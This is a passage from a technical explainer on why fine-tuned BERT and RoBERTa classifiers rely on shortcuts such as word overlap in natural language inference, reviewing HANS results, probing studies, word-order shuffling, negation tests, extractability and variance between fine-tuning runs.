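BERT did worst on passive premises. In one run, the added data included passives with correct hypotheses but none with reversed roles, and BERT scored 0% on the reversed ones. In another run, the added data included only passives with reversed roles, and BERT scored 0% on the correct ones. Apparently it had learned to give every passive premise whichever label the added passives had. The extra data had thus created a new shortcut, and Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting examples can do the same.

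The retraining also helped on another team's dataset of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. On pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that long sentences improved less because most sentences in HANS are short.

### Missing syntax or missing examples?

BERT might fail on HANS because it didn't learn the necessary grammar in pretraining, or because it learned the grammar but doesn't use it, since almost nothing in MultiNLI requires it. McCoy and colleagues favor the second explanation, partly because BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling subjects from objects.

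Probes of BERT's vectors also show that the pretrained model has the information it would need to reject a hypothesis that swaps the premise's subject and object. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes on ordinary sentences to tell subjects from objects. They then swapped the two nouns, so that "The chef chopped the onion" became "The onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, the probes were highly accurate on both versions.

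BERT has little need to use word order on MultiNLI. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words of MultiNLI pairs and found that NLI models mostly kept their answers. For 98.7% of the pairs, at least one shuffled version still got the correct label. This measure is lenient, since one lucky shuffle is enough, but the result fits the idea that classifiers can do well on this dataset without relying much on word order.

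The preference for entailment also seems to come from fine-tuning. Rajaee and colleagues put a blank between the premise and hypothesis and had pretrained BERT fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". It got 57.5% of the entailed HANS pairs right and 53.1% of the non-entailed pairs. After fine-tuning on fewer than a hundred MultiNLI examples, it got 98.3% and 3.3% right. The scores before fine-tuning show that BERT started without the bias, but they are too close to guessing to show that it understood the sentences well.

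Results from RoBERTa-large are better evidence that fine-tuning can remove an existing ability. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of prompt in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, and the model scored 62.6% on HANS before any fine-tuning. Training the model on 512 MultiNLI examples per label raised its MultiNLI score from 51.1% to 84.3% but lowered its HANS score to 54.8%. Its accuracy on overlap pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow fell below 10%.

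Min and colleagues tested the two explanations more directly. If BERT has the grammar but doesn't use it, a few examples of one construction should be enough to improve its performance on others. If it lacks the grammar, it should need many examples of each. They took sentences from MultiNLI, swapped subject and object, and added the results to the training data as non-entailments. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 405 such pairs, about 0.1% of the training set. These are BERT's accuracies on HANS pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow:

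| Type of pair | Ordinary training | With 405 swapped sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swaps | 19% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases | 41% | 81% |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 77% |
| Conjunctions | 45% | 69% |
| Passives | 1% | 29% |
| Subsequence heuristic, all types | 5% | 25% |
| Constituent heuristic, all types | 13% | 23% |

The 19% for swaps in the first column is an average over 100 training runs. Results vary considerably between runs, so this average is compatible with the 0% that McCoy and colleagues found in one run.

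For subject-object swaps, missing training examples are clearly the better explanation. A model that couldn't already distinguish subjects from objects would be very unlikely to learn to do so from 405 sentences, especially well enough to handle new vocabulary perfectly. The gains on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions also support this explanation, but they came partly from BERT rejecting more hypotheses in general. Its accuracy on overlap pairs where the hypothesis was entailed fell from 96% to 77%.

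BERT may also have learned a rule cruder than grammar, such as rejecting a hypothesis that starts with a different noun than the premise. In Min and colleagues' examples, this rule works for the first four rows of the table. It fails on passives, because the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" and the incorrect hypothesis "The senators helped the managers" start with the same noun. The rule would also explain why accuracy on correct passives fell from 100% to 67%. But it can't fully explain the results, because BERT still accepted most subsequence hypotheses that start with a different noun, such as "The scientist shouted" after "The managers near the scientist shouted".

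Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may lack the grammar of passives. After they added 1,215 training pairs made from passive sentences, it still got only 1% of the reversed ones right. But when McCoy and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs for each of the two passive templates, BERT learned to tell them apart perfectly. Its vectors must therefore contain enough information to separate the two, at least in simple sentences. It seems to lack a general connection between active and passive sentences that it could learn to use from training on other constructions.

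## What BERT's internal representations hold

BERT's trouble with passives raises the question of how much grammar and meaning its vectors contain before fine-tuning. Much of the evidence comes from probes.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT's vectors distinguish subjects from objects. She collects sentences in which linguists have marked both, runs them through BERT, and saves the vector of each marked word. She then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict "subject" or "object" from a single vector, and tests it on new sentences. Unlike fine-tuning, training the probe leaves BERT unchanged.

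A high score alone doesn't show that the vectors carry information from context. A probe could do well just by recognizing the word, because chefs usually chop and onions usually get chopped. The researcher therefore trains the same kind of probe on the vectors from the bottom of the model, before any layer has mixed in the surrounding words. Any improvement over that baseline must come from context.

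Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, made this comparison for a wide range of properties. They call their method edge probing, because most of the properties are labelled links, or edges, between two parts of a sentence. For "Mary pushed John", the probe might get only the vectors of "Mary" and "pushed", and have to predict that Mary did the pushing. These are the F1 scores for BERT-large:

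| What the probe predicts | Word vectors alone | With BERT's layers |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Core roles (who did what to whom) | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Other roles, such as purpose or cause | 76.9 | 86.9 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| The same for pronouns that grammar leaves ambiguous | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Finer properties, such as whether Mary was aware of pushing (two datasets) | 79.6 and 81.6 | 85.8 and 84.1 |
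| Real-world relation, such as cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Tenney and colleagues conclude that such models encode syntax more than higher-level semantics. Cues explain part of the improvement in the last row, which seems to contradict this conclusion. For example, a sentence that contains "caused" probably describes a cause and its effect. For ELMo, a slightly older model, giving the probe a list of the words in the sentence produced more than 70% of the improvement. The score for ambiguous pronouns has a margin of error of about six points, so that gain might be small too.

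The 94.6 score for core roles is much harder to dismiss, and it fits other evidence that pretrained BERT can tell subjects from objects.

### Syntax trees

Linguists describe the grammar of a sentence as a tree of links between words. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", an example from Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "was" is linked to "chef", even though "store" comes right before it. A reader who missed this link would think the store was out of food.

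Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT's vectors contain whole trees of this kind. If two words are three links apart in the tree, their vectors should be three units apart by some measure of distance. The vectors also have to hold a lot of other information, so the probe looks for a table of weights $B$ that picks out the relevant part:

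$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two words. Training adjusts $B$ until the squared distances match the number of links as closely as possible. To recover the tree for a new sentence, Hewitt and Manning computed the distance between every pair of words and connected all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance.

The probe put 82.5% of the links in the right place for BERT-large and 79.8% for BERT-base. Connecting each word to the next one gets 48.9% right. On a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, the probe reached 59.8%, so it can't simply construct the trees from any vectors that mix in context. The trees also take up only a small part of BERT-large's 1,024-dimensional vectors, since giving $B$ more than 64 to 128 dimensions didn't help.

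These trees would be enough to reject many of the hypotheses that fine-tuned BERT wrongly accepts on HANS, such as "The lawyer danced" given the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced". But 82.5% is well short of perfect, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it is unclear whether such probes find abstract syntax or rely on other factors, such as how far apart two words are in the sentence.

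### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn things that BERT never did. If BERT's vectors only identify the words in a sentence, a powerful enough probe trained on enough examples could learn the grammar from those examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech out of 45, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. These labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can only predict them by memorizing which label goes with which word. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task its selectivity. They tested two kinds of probe on ELMo's vectors, a linear one, which only computes weighted sums, and one with an extra layer:

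| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With an extra layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the second could have memorized most of its answers. For grammatical links between words, a probe with an extra layer scored slightly higher on the random task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

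Tenney and colleagues' probe had two layers, so its scores may partly reflect what the probe itself learned. The same kind of probe could also memorize words in their baseline but did much worse there, which is some evidence against memorization as the explanation. The baseline can't rule out that BERT's layers only pass along the neighbouring words and the probe does the rest of the task. For ELMo, though, replacing the trained layers with random ones removed over 70% of the improvement over the baseline, so most of that improvement came from what the model had learned.

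Selectivity is also an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels. That made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that accuracy on random labels may depend on the vectors as well as the probe. A probe has to identify each word to solve the control task, and some vectors make that easier than others.

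Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the cue they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on vectors from different points in a language model's reasoning, where later vectors were less likely to have the property of interest. A probe could exploit this by detecting only a vector's position, so the controls shuffled the labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

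### Removing the information

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in BERT's representations. To test whether BERT uses that information, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed it and checked whether BERT got worse at predicting words.

They did this by training a linear probe and then deleting whatever it relied on. If the probe's weights are $w$ and a word's vector is $h$, the new vector is

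$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For example, if $w$ is (0, 1, 1) and $h$ is (2, 3, 1), then $h'$ is (2, 1, −1). The probe's score, $w \cdot h'$, is now zero for every word, so the probe can no longer tell words apart. Since other parts of the vector may hold the same information, Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the new vectors and repeated the process until no linear probe did better than guessing. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random directions from the original vectors, because deleting any directions might make predictions worse.

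BERT-base correctly filled in 57.0% of blanked-out words. Its accuracy fell to 33.3% when researchers removed information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from its internal representations, but only to 54.6% when they removed random directions instead. BERT therefore seems to use parts of speech to predict words. Without that information, it filled some blanks with "rotate" instead of "and", or "say" instead of "of".

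A probe could detect where phrases begin with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer, but removing this information from the top layer lowered word prediction accuracy by less than a percentage point. BERT may use the information earlier, since removing it from the middle layers did more damage. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe detected a property and how much BERT depended on it, but with only six properties, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

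The removal method turned out to be too destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the study and compared the original method, INLP, with newer ones such as LEACE. With nothing removed, BERT's accuracy in their test was 94.1%:

| Information removed | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
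|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP made 779 deletions to remove grammatical relations, although a vector in BERT-base has only 768 numbers. Unsurprisingly, random deletions on this scale did even more harm. LEACE needed only 41 deletions, and removing grammatical relations still did more damage than removing random information. The LEACE result is better evidence that BERT uses grammar, but it suggests a much smaller effect than the original figures did.

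The effect might be larger in a harder test. The input here included the words to be predicted, so BERT could get most of them right by copying. Predicting words is also a different task from labelling texts, and a fine-tuned classifier may use different information.

### Negation

BERT seems to handle grammar fairly well but negation much worse. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, gave pretrained BERT sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and compared the probabilities it assigned to a true ending ("bird") and a false one ("tree"). BERT always gave the true ending the higher probability, but it did the same for the false ending, now "bird", in negated sentences such as "A robin is not a ___". Its top two predictions for that negated sentence were "robin" and "bird".

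Ettinger chose these sentences partly because they briefly mislead people too. In the original experiment, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after the last word showed the same preference for "bird" after "not", although people get the answer right when they have time to think.

BERT did much better on sentences that someone might plausibly say. It rated "difficult" as more likely than "easy" after "Most smokers find that quitting is very", and the opposite after "isn't very". BERT-large rated the true ending as more likely for all the natural negated sentences, but for none of the less natural ones, such as those denying that vitamins are good. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements are more common in the training data. There were only 16 of these extra items.

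The robin result is weaker evidence about meaning than it seems, because BERT learned to predict what people write, not what is true. People rarely write that a robin is not a tree. They usually write that something is "not a bird" when it could be mistaken for one, so "bird" might be a good prediction for the missing word. Still, a model that could handle negation in general should have scored above 0%, and BERT's tendency to predict related words would explain why it didn't.

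Ettinger's other tests show that pretrained BERT is somewhat sensitive to word order. It should give "served" a higher probability after "which customer the waitress had" than after "which waitress the customer had". BERT-large did so for 86.4% of such sentence pairs, but by more than 0.01 for only 43.2%. When people completed the sentences, the share who chose the expected word differed between the two versions by 0.23 on average.

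### Shuffled words

Fine-tuned classifiers often ignore word order almost completely. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, took examples that classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had labelled correctly, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. They also tried swapping just two nouns, as in "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" This table shows how often the label stayed the same:

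| Task | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Does this passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |
| Is this film review positive? | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Do these two questions mean the same thing? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Is this sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% |

Pham and colleagues expect a system that understands language to reject shuffled sentences or guess at random. That is too strict for some tasks, such as sentiment classification, because most people could tell that "the film thrilling performances are 's" is praise.

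The results for pairs of questions are more worrying. Half of the original pairs meant the same thing and half didn't. After a swap, pairs with different meanings should usually keep their label, but many pairs with the same meaning should lose it. Even if all the pairs with different meanings kept their label, an overall figure of 86.9% would mean that the classifiers still labelled about 74% of the other pairs as having the same meaning.

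The last row is the best evidence that BERT-type models can use word order. An ungrammatical sentence normally stays ungrammatical after shuffling, so 50.7% means that the classifiers rejected nearly all of the sentences that had been grammatical before shuffling. These classifiers came from the same pretrained models as the others, but their task requires them to use word order.

Sinha and colleagues tried 100 shuffles of each NLI pair and found that 98.7% of pairs had at least one shuffle that was labelled correctly, but random guessing would almost match that figure with so many tries. A better measure is how often the shuffles kept the original pair's label. When RoBERTa-large had labelled the original pair correctly, it gave the same label to 70.7% of the shuffles. A classifier that ignored word order would have scored 100%, and one that guessed about 33%.

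Two NLI experts correctly labelled 58% and 38% of a sample of sentence pairs whose words had been shuffled. Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign that RoBERTa doesn't process language as people do. The comparison is unfair because the researchers had picked only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, but the experts clearly found the task hard.

They also trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled pairs. Its accuracy on normal pairs didn't fall, while the share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle dropped from 98.4% to 32.8%. A classifier that gave every shuffled pair the same label would score about a third, so RoBERTa had probably learned to recognize shuffled text almost perfectly, although they see room for improvement because the share isn't close to zero. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports that BERT also becomes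 highly sensitive to shuffling if it is trained with an extra label for invalid input.

Models can learn about word order even from shuffled text. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) examines a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had pretrained on sentences with their words in random order. A linear probe of this model could tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence 71.8% of the time, compared with 80.4% for normal RoBERTa and 50.2% for a version without information about position. The shuffled model's nearly normal scores on standard tasks are therefore weaker evidence that word order hardly matters than they seemed.

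One reason is that the shuffling moved whole words, before the program split them into pieces. "Flight" still came right before "less" in "flightless", so the model could learn that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

Word order matters more when a task has fewer cues. Pretraining on shuffled text lowered scores by an average of 3.3 points on the standard tasks, but by 8.1 on a group of harder ones. In one of these, a model has to work out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Two of the tasks with the largest differences came from datasets whose creators had removed examples that a model could solve with simple cues. Papadimitriou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why word order often seems to make no difference to models. The words "chef", "chopped" and "onion"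 are usually enough to tell who chopped what, whatever their order.

### Can text alone teach meaning?

All of this information comes from predicting words. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no amount of such training can teach a model meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Because text contains the expressions but not the intentions, they conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn how the two are related.

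They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. By studying patterns in their messages, it learns to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never encountered sticks or bears, and can't help.

Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. This counts against the prediction that such questions would expose a system trained on text, but it doesn't refute the argument, because chatbots have also learned from human feedback and often from images. The argument also doesn't fully apply to BERT classifiers, because Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn aspects of meaning from data that specify how texts are related in meaning, as NLI labels do.

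Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, argue that plain text reveals such relations too, because people try to avoid redundancy. Someone who has just written "Two dogs are running through a field" is unlikely to add "There are animals outdoors", which follows from it. Merrill et al. prove that if speakers avoid redundancy in a certain way, a model that perfectly predicts which sentences occur together contains enough information to determine which sentences entail which.

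Real speakers don't fit that assumption very well. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried a similar test on actual language models. The test detected entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction. Entailed sentences were more likely to follow, perhaps because people often repeat and explain themselves. Text therefore contains evidence about entailment, though a model could also pick up this pattern as just another cue.

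Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts and doesn't require a link to the world. "Unicorn" is meaningful although there are no unicorns, and someone who has only read about them can still reason correctly about them. If they are right, whether a model has captured meaning depends on how its internal states relate to each other, and we can't determine that from its training data.

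Experiments can show whether BERT's vectors distinguish a robin from a tree, whether they register "not", whether a classifier uses that information, and how much a model learns about entailment from text alone. They can't settle whether these relations amount to meaning without a connection to the world. Bender and Koller use "meaning" differently from Piantadosi and Hill, so the two pairs could agree about every result and still disagree about that. For someone choosing a classifier, it matters more whether fine-tuning uses the information BERT already has.

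## What decides whether fine-tuning learns the meaning or the cue

BERT's vectors contain enough grammatical information to determine who mentioned whom, yet BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI usually predicts that "The artist mentioned the senators" follows from "The senators mentioned the artist". In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to explain such failures by how easily a model can extract the right feature compared with the cue, and how many training examples separate the feature from the cue.

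### When two rules fit the same data

In their experiments with English, the models had to decide whether a sentence is grammatical. "Ever" can follow a negation, but only if the negation applies to the right part of the sentence:

| Sentence | Has a negation word | Negation applies to "ever" | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No student who was wrong ever resigned. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The student who was wrong ever resigned. | No | No | No |
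| The student who was not wrong ever resigned. | Yes | No | No |

If the training data contain no sentences like the last one, a classifier can get every label right either by learning the grammar or by looking for a negation word. Both rules fit the data equally well, so the data can't determine which one fine-tuning will find.

Sentences like the last one are counterexamples to the cue. Suppose 20 of 2,000 training sentences are counterexamples. A classifier that always gives 99% probability to the label the cue suggests has an error of 4.61 on each counterexample and 0.01 on every other sentence, or 0.056 on average. An equally confident classifier that follows the grammar has an average error of 0.010. With only two counterexamples, the cue-based classifier's average falls to 0.015, so learning the grammar would reduce it by only about 0.005.

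### Measuring how easily a model extracts a feature

Lovering and colleagues measured extractability with a code length. Imagine sending someone the labels for a list of sentences that they already have. The labels go out in blocks, and after each block the receiver trains a classifier on everything received so far. The better this classifier predicts the next labels, the fewer bits they cost:

$$L = n_1 + \sum_{k \geq 2}\ \sum_{i \in \text{block } k} -\log_2 p_{k-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

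Here $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, which take one bit each to encode, and $p_{k-1}$ is the classifier trained on the blocks before block $k$. A feature that a model learns after a few examples has a short code.

Take eight sentences in blocks of two, two and four. For the negation word, let the classifier give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after two examples and 0.99 after four. For the grammatical feature, let the probabilities be 0.5 and 0.7:

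| Feature | First two | Next two | Last four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word | 2 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.06 bits | 2.36 bits |
| Negation applies to "ever" | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.06 bits | 6.06 bits |

Dividing the cue's code length by the target feature's gives a relative extractability of 0.39. A value below 1 means that the cue is easier to extract than the target feature. Lovering and colleagues predicted that a model needs more counterexamples to stop relying on the cue when this ratio is lower.

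The first test used a small network without pretraining, which had to classify sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of a 2. In one task, the label depended on whether the sequence contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2, and the ratio was 1.26. Counterexamples making up 0.1% of the 200,000 training sequences were enough to eliminate the errors. In another task, the label depended on whether the first and last numbers matched. Encoding that feature took 398 kilobits, about twice as many as sending 200,000 labels without a classifier, because the network overfitted the early blocks. The ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training data contradicted the cue.

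Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT and other pretrained models on 20 combinations of a grammatical feature and a cue. BERT could learn all 20 grammatical features almost perfectly when no cue was available, so any failure had to come from adding the cue. For each combination, they looked for the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model got nearly everything right. The rank correlation between this share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT and −0.74 for RoBERTa, although the extractability of the cue alone predicted RoBERTa's results almost as well (−0.73). When the grammatical feature was easier to extract than the cue, models could learn it without any counterexamples.

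These correlations are less surprising than they first seem. Lovering and colleagues describe extractability as something probes measure, but they let the whole model change during the measurement, whereas an ordinary probe leaves it unchanged. For the English sentences, they measured how quickly a model learned to tell counterexamples from grammatical sentences, which is very close to what fine-tuning then had to teach it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, reports that the features that dominate in a probe only weakly predict those that dominate in fine-tuning. BERT's high probe scores for grammar are therefore weak evidence about which rule it will learn from MultiNLI.

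Lovering and colleagues also say they haven't shown that extractability causes the difference, but their account fits the HANS results well. Checking whether a hypothesis contains any new words is probably much easier for BERT than comparing who did what in two sentences, and training on MultiNLI does very little to encourage that comparison.

### Learning from a few hundred counterexamples

Few examples in MultiNLI's training set contradict the word-overlap cue, though counts differ. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. The paper that introduced HANS had reported 261, presumably because it matched words differently. Even 727 is less than 0.2% of the training set.

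Pretrained models do learn something from these pairs. Tu and colleagues showed this by removing the non-entailed pairs with the most word overlap and retraining the models. With 6.4% of the training data removed this way, most pretrained models did about as badly on HANS as guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. But 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, so most of the removed hypotheses must have contained at least one word that wasn't in the premise. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of losing the 727 full counterexamples from the effect of losing pairs that merely resembled them.

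The pattern of errors on HANS points the same way. About 85% of the 727 pairs contradict only the broadest heuristic, lexical overlap, and that is where BERT did best. It got 76% of the lexical overlap pairs right, 59% of the constituent pairs and 53% of the subsequence pairs. (These figures include pairs where the hypothesis does follow, so guessing would score 50%.)

BERT also needs more training to learn from rare examples. Researchers usually fine-tune it for three or four epochs (passes through the training data) because accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs levels off by then. Tu and colleagues trained it for up to 20 epochs. Accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, and the training error on non-entailed pairs with high overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Their BERT-base averaged 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in the original study. Training that stops when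 the ordinary test score levels off may therefore end before BERT has learned from the counterexamples.

Tu and colleagues tested the same models on a second task, detecting duplicate questions. PAWS is a challenge set for this task, with pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?":

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | Duplicate questions | PAWS |
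|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Without pretraining, the same network learned nothing useful for HANS from the same counterexamples. Larger models and more pretraining helped a lot on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS.

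One reason is that the duplicate-question data contain only 247 comparable counterexamples. Another is that PAWS is harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are on average more than twice as long as HANS sentences and have more complex grammar. HANS also comes from only 30 templates, which the models may have partly memorized. Enough counterexamples for one shortcut may be far too few for another, as Lovering and colleagues' account would predict.

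### Pretraining changes which rule a model learns

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined how much pretraining a model needs before it tends to learn grammatical rules rather than surface ones. They pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on 1 million to 1 billion words each and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words.

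Each of their 20 tasks combined a grammatical feature with a surface feature. For instance, the grammatical feature might be a main verb ending in "-ing", as in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not "Cats who are eating mice purr", and the surface feature might be the word "the". In the training data, every sentence with such a main verb would also contain "the", and no other sentence would. They then tested the fine-tuned models on sentences where the two features disagreed. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so memorization is a less likely explanation for any success.

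Most of the models could learn the grammatical features when no surface feature was available, including many with little pretraining. They differed in how many counterexamples they needed once there was a competing surface feature:

| Words in pretraining | Counterexamples needed before grammatical rules began to win out |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% of the training data |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
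| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Sometimes none |

Without counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base often learned the grammatical rule, and even it often learned the surface rule instead. Most models ignored sentence length but readily used title case. To learn a rule about irregular past-tense verbs instead of one about capitalization, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples among 10,000 training sentences, while the models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100.

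The amount of text may not be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on news and web pages, while the 12 new models were pretrained only on Wikipedia and books. But the gap between representing a feature and using it is large, and it helps reconcile BERT's probe results with its behaviour. The original BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words, which is between the amount at which models still relied on surface rules and the amount at which they began to rely on grammatical ones without help.

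### A hundred copies of the same classifier

When the data and the pretrained model don't determine whether fine-tuning learns the meaning or the cue, chance can. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI 100 times. Every run used the same pretrained weights and training examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer, which has about 2,300 of BERT's 110 million parameters.

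On ordinary MultiNLI pairs, all 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On HANS pairs where every hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow, their scores varied enormously:

| Type of pair | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 33% | 67% |
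| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Someone who fine-tuned BERT only once would conclude that it had some grasp of subjects and objects if they got the 66% run, or none if they got the 0% run. They couldn't tell from the ordinary test scores that another run might give a different answer. Chance made little difference to the results on passive sentences, which fits the idea that BERT lacks a general connection between active and passive sentences.

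On ordinary data, all 100 runs also mislabeled the same 526 of 9,815 MultiNLI pairs. Some of the dataset's labels for these pairs are questionable, but one of the pairs the runs got wrong has a premise reporting that a man left one horse behind and borrowed another, and a hypothesis that swaps the horses' names.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can settle on many different solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this on the same 100 classifiers by mixing their parameters in pairs:

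$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_B$$

Moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gradually turns classifier $B$ into classifier $A$. If the error on MultiNLI stays low all the way, the two classifiers are in the same low-error region. If the error rises and then falls again, a region of higher error lies between them.

The classifiers fell into two main groups. The 12 in the smaller group averaged 9.6% accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow, and the 88 in the larger group averaged 30.1%. On MultiNLI the two groups scored almost the same, at 83.9% and 84.4%. The smaller group behaved as if it compared unordered collections of words. The larger group was more sensitive to grammar but had a grammatical shortcut of its own, since its classifiers tended to do worse at rejecting hypotheses that are complete clauses of the premise.

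The split explains only about 30% of the variance in scores among the 100 runs, calculated from Juneja and colleagues' averages and standard deviations. Scores within the larger group had a standard deviation of 11 points.

More training doesn't reliably move a classifier from one group to the other. Juneja and colleagues tracked duplicate-question classifiers during fine-tuning and found that those near the boundary could move into the larger group, while those well inside the smaller group moved further in. They found no clear groups among RoBERTa classifiers, which also did much better on lexical overlap, so longer pretraining may make the outcome depend less on chance.

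### RoBERTa avoids one shortcut but not another

Ravuru and Srivastava provide a recent comparison of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base under ordinary fine-tuning, with three runs of each. Besides MultiNLI, they used a collection of online comments in which people had marked toxic ones and mentions of eight demographic identities. Their worst-group accuracy divides the comments into 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and label, and reports the accuracy for the group where the classifier does worst:

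| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 59.0% | 55.7% |

RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, close to the 74.1% that Tu and colleagues found, and its lead over BERT is far too large to be luck. It also ignored three cues for contradiction that BERT relied on. But half of the HANS pairs are entailed. If RoBERTa labels almost all of those correctly, as BERT does, it still labels about half of the other pairs as entailed when they aren't.

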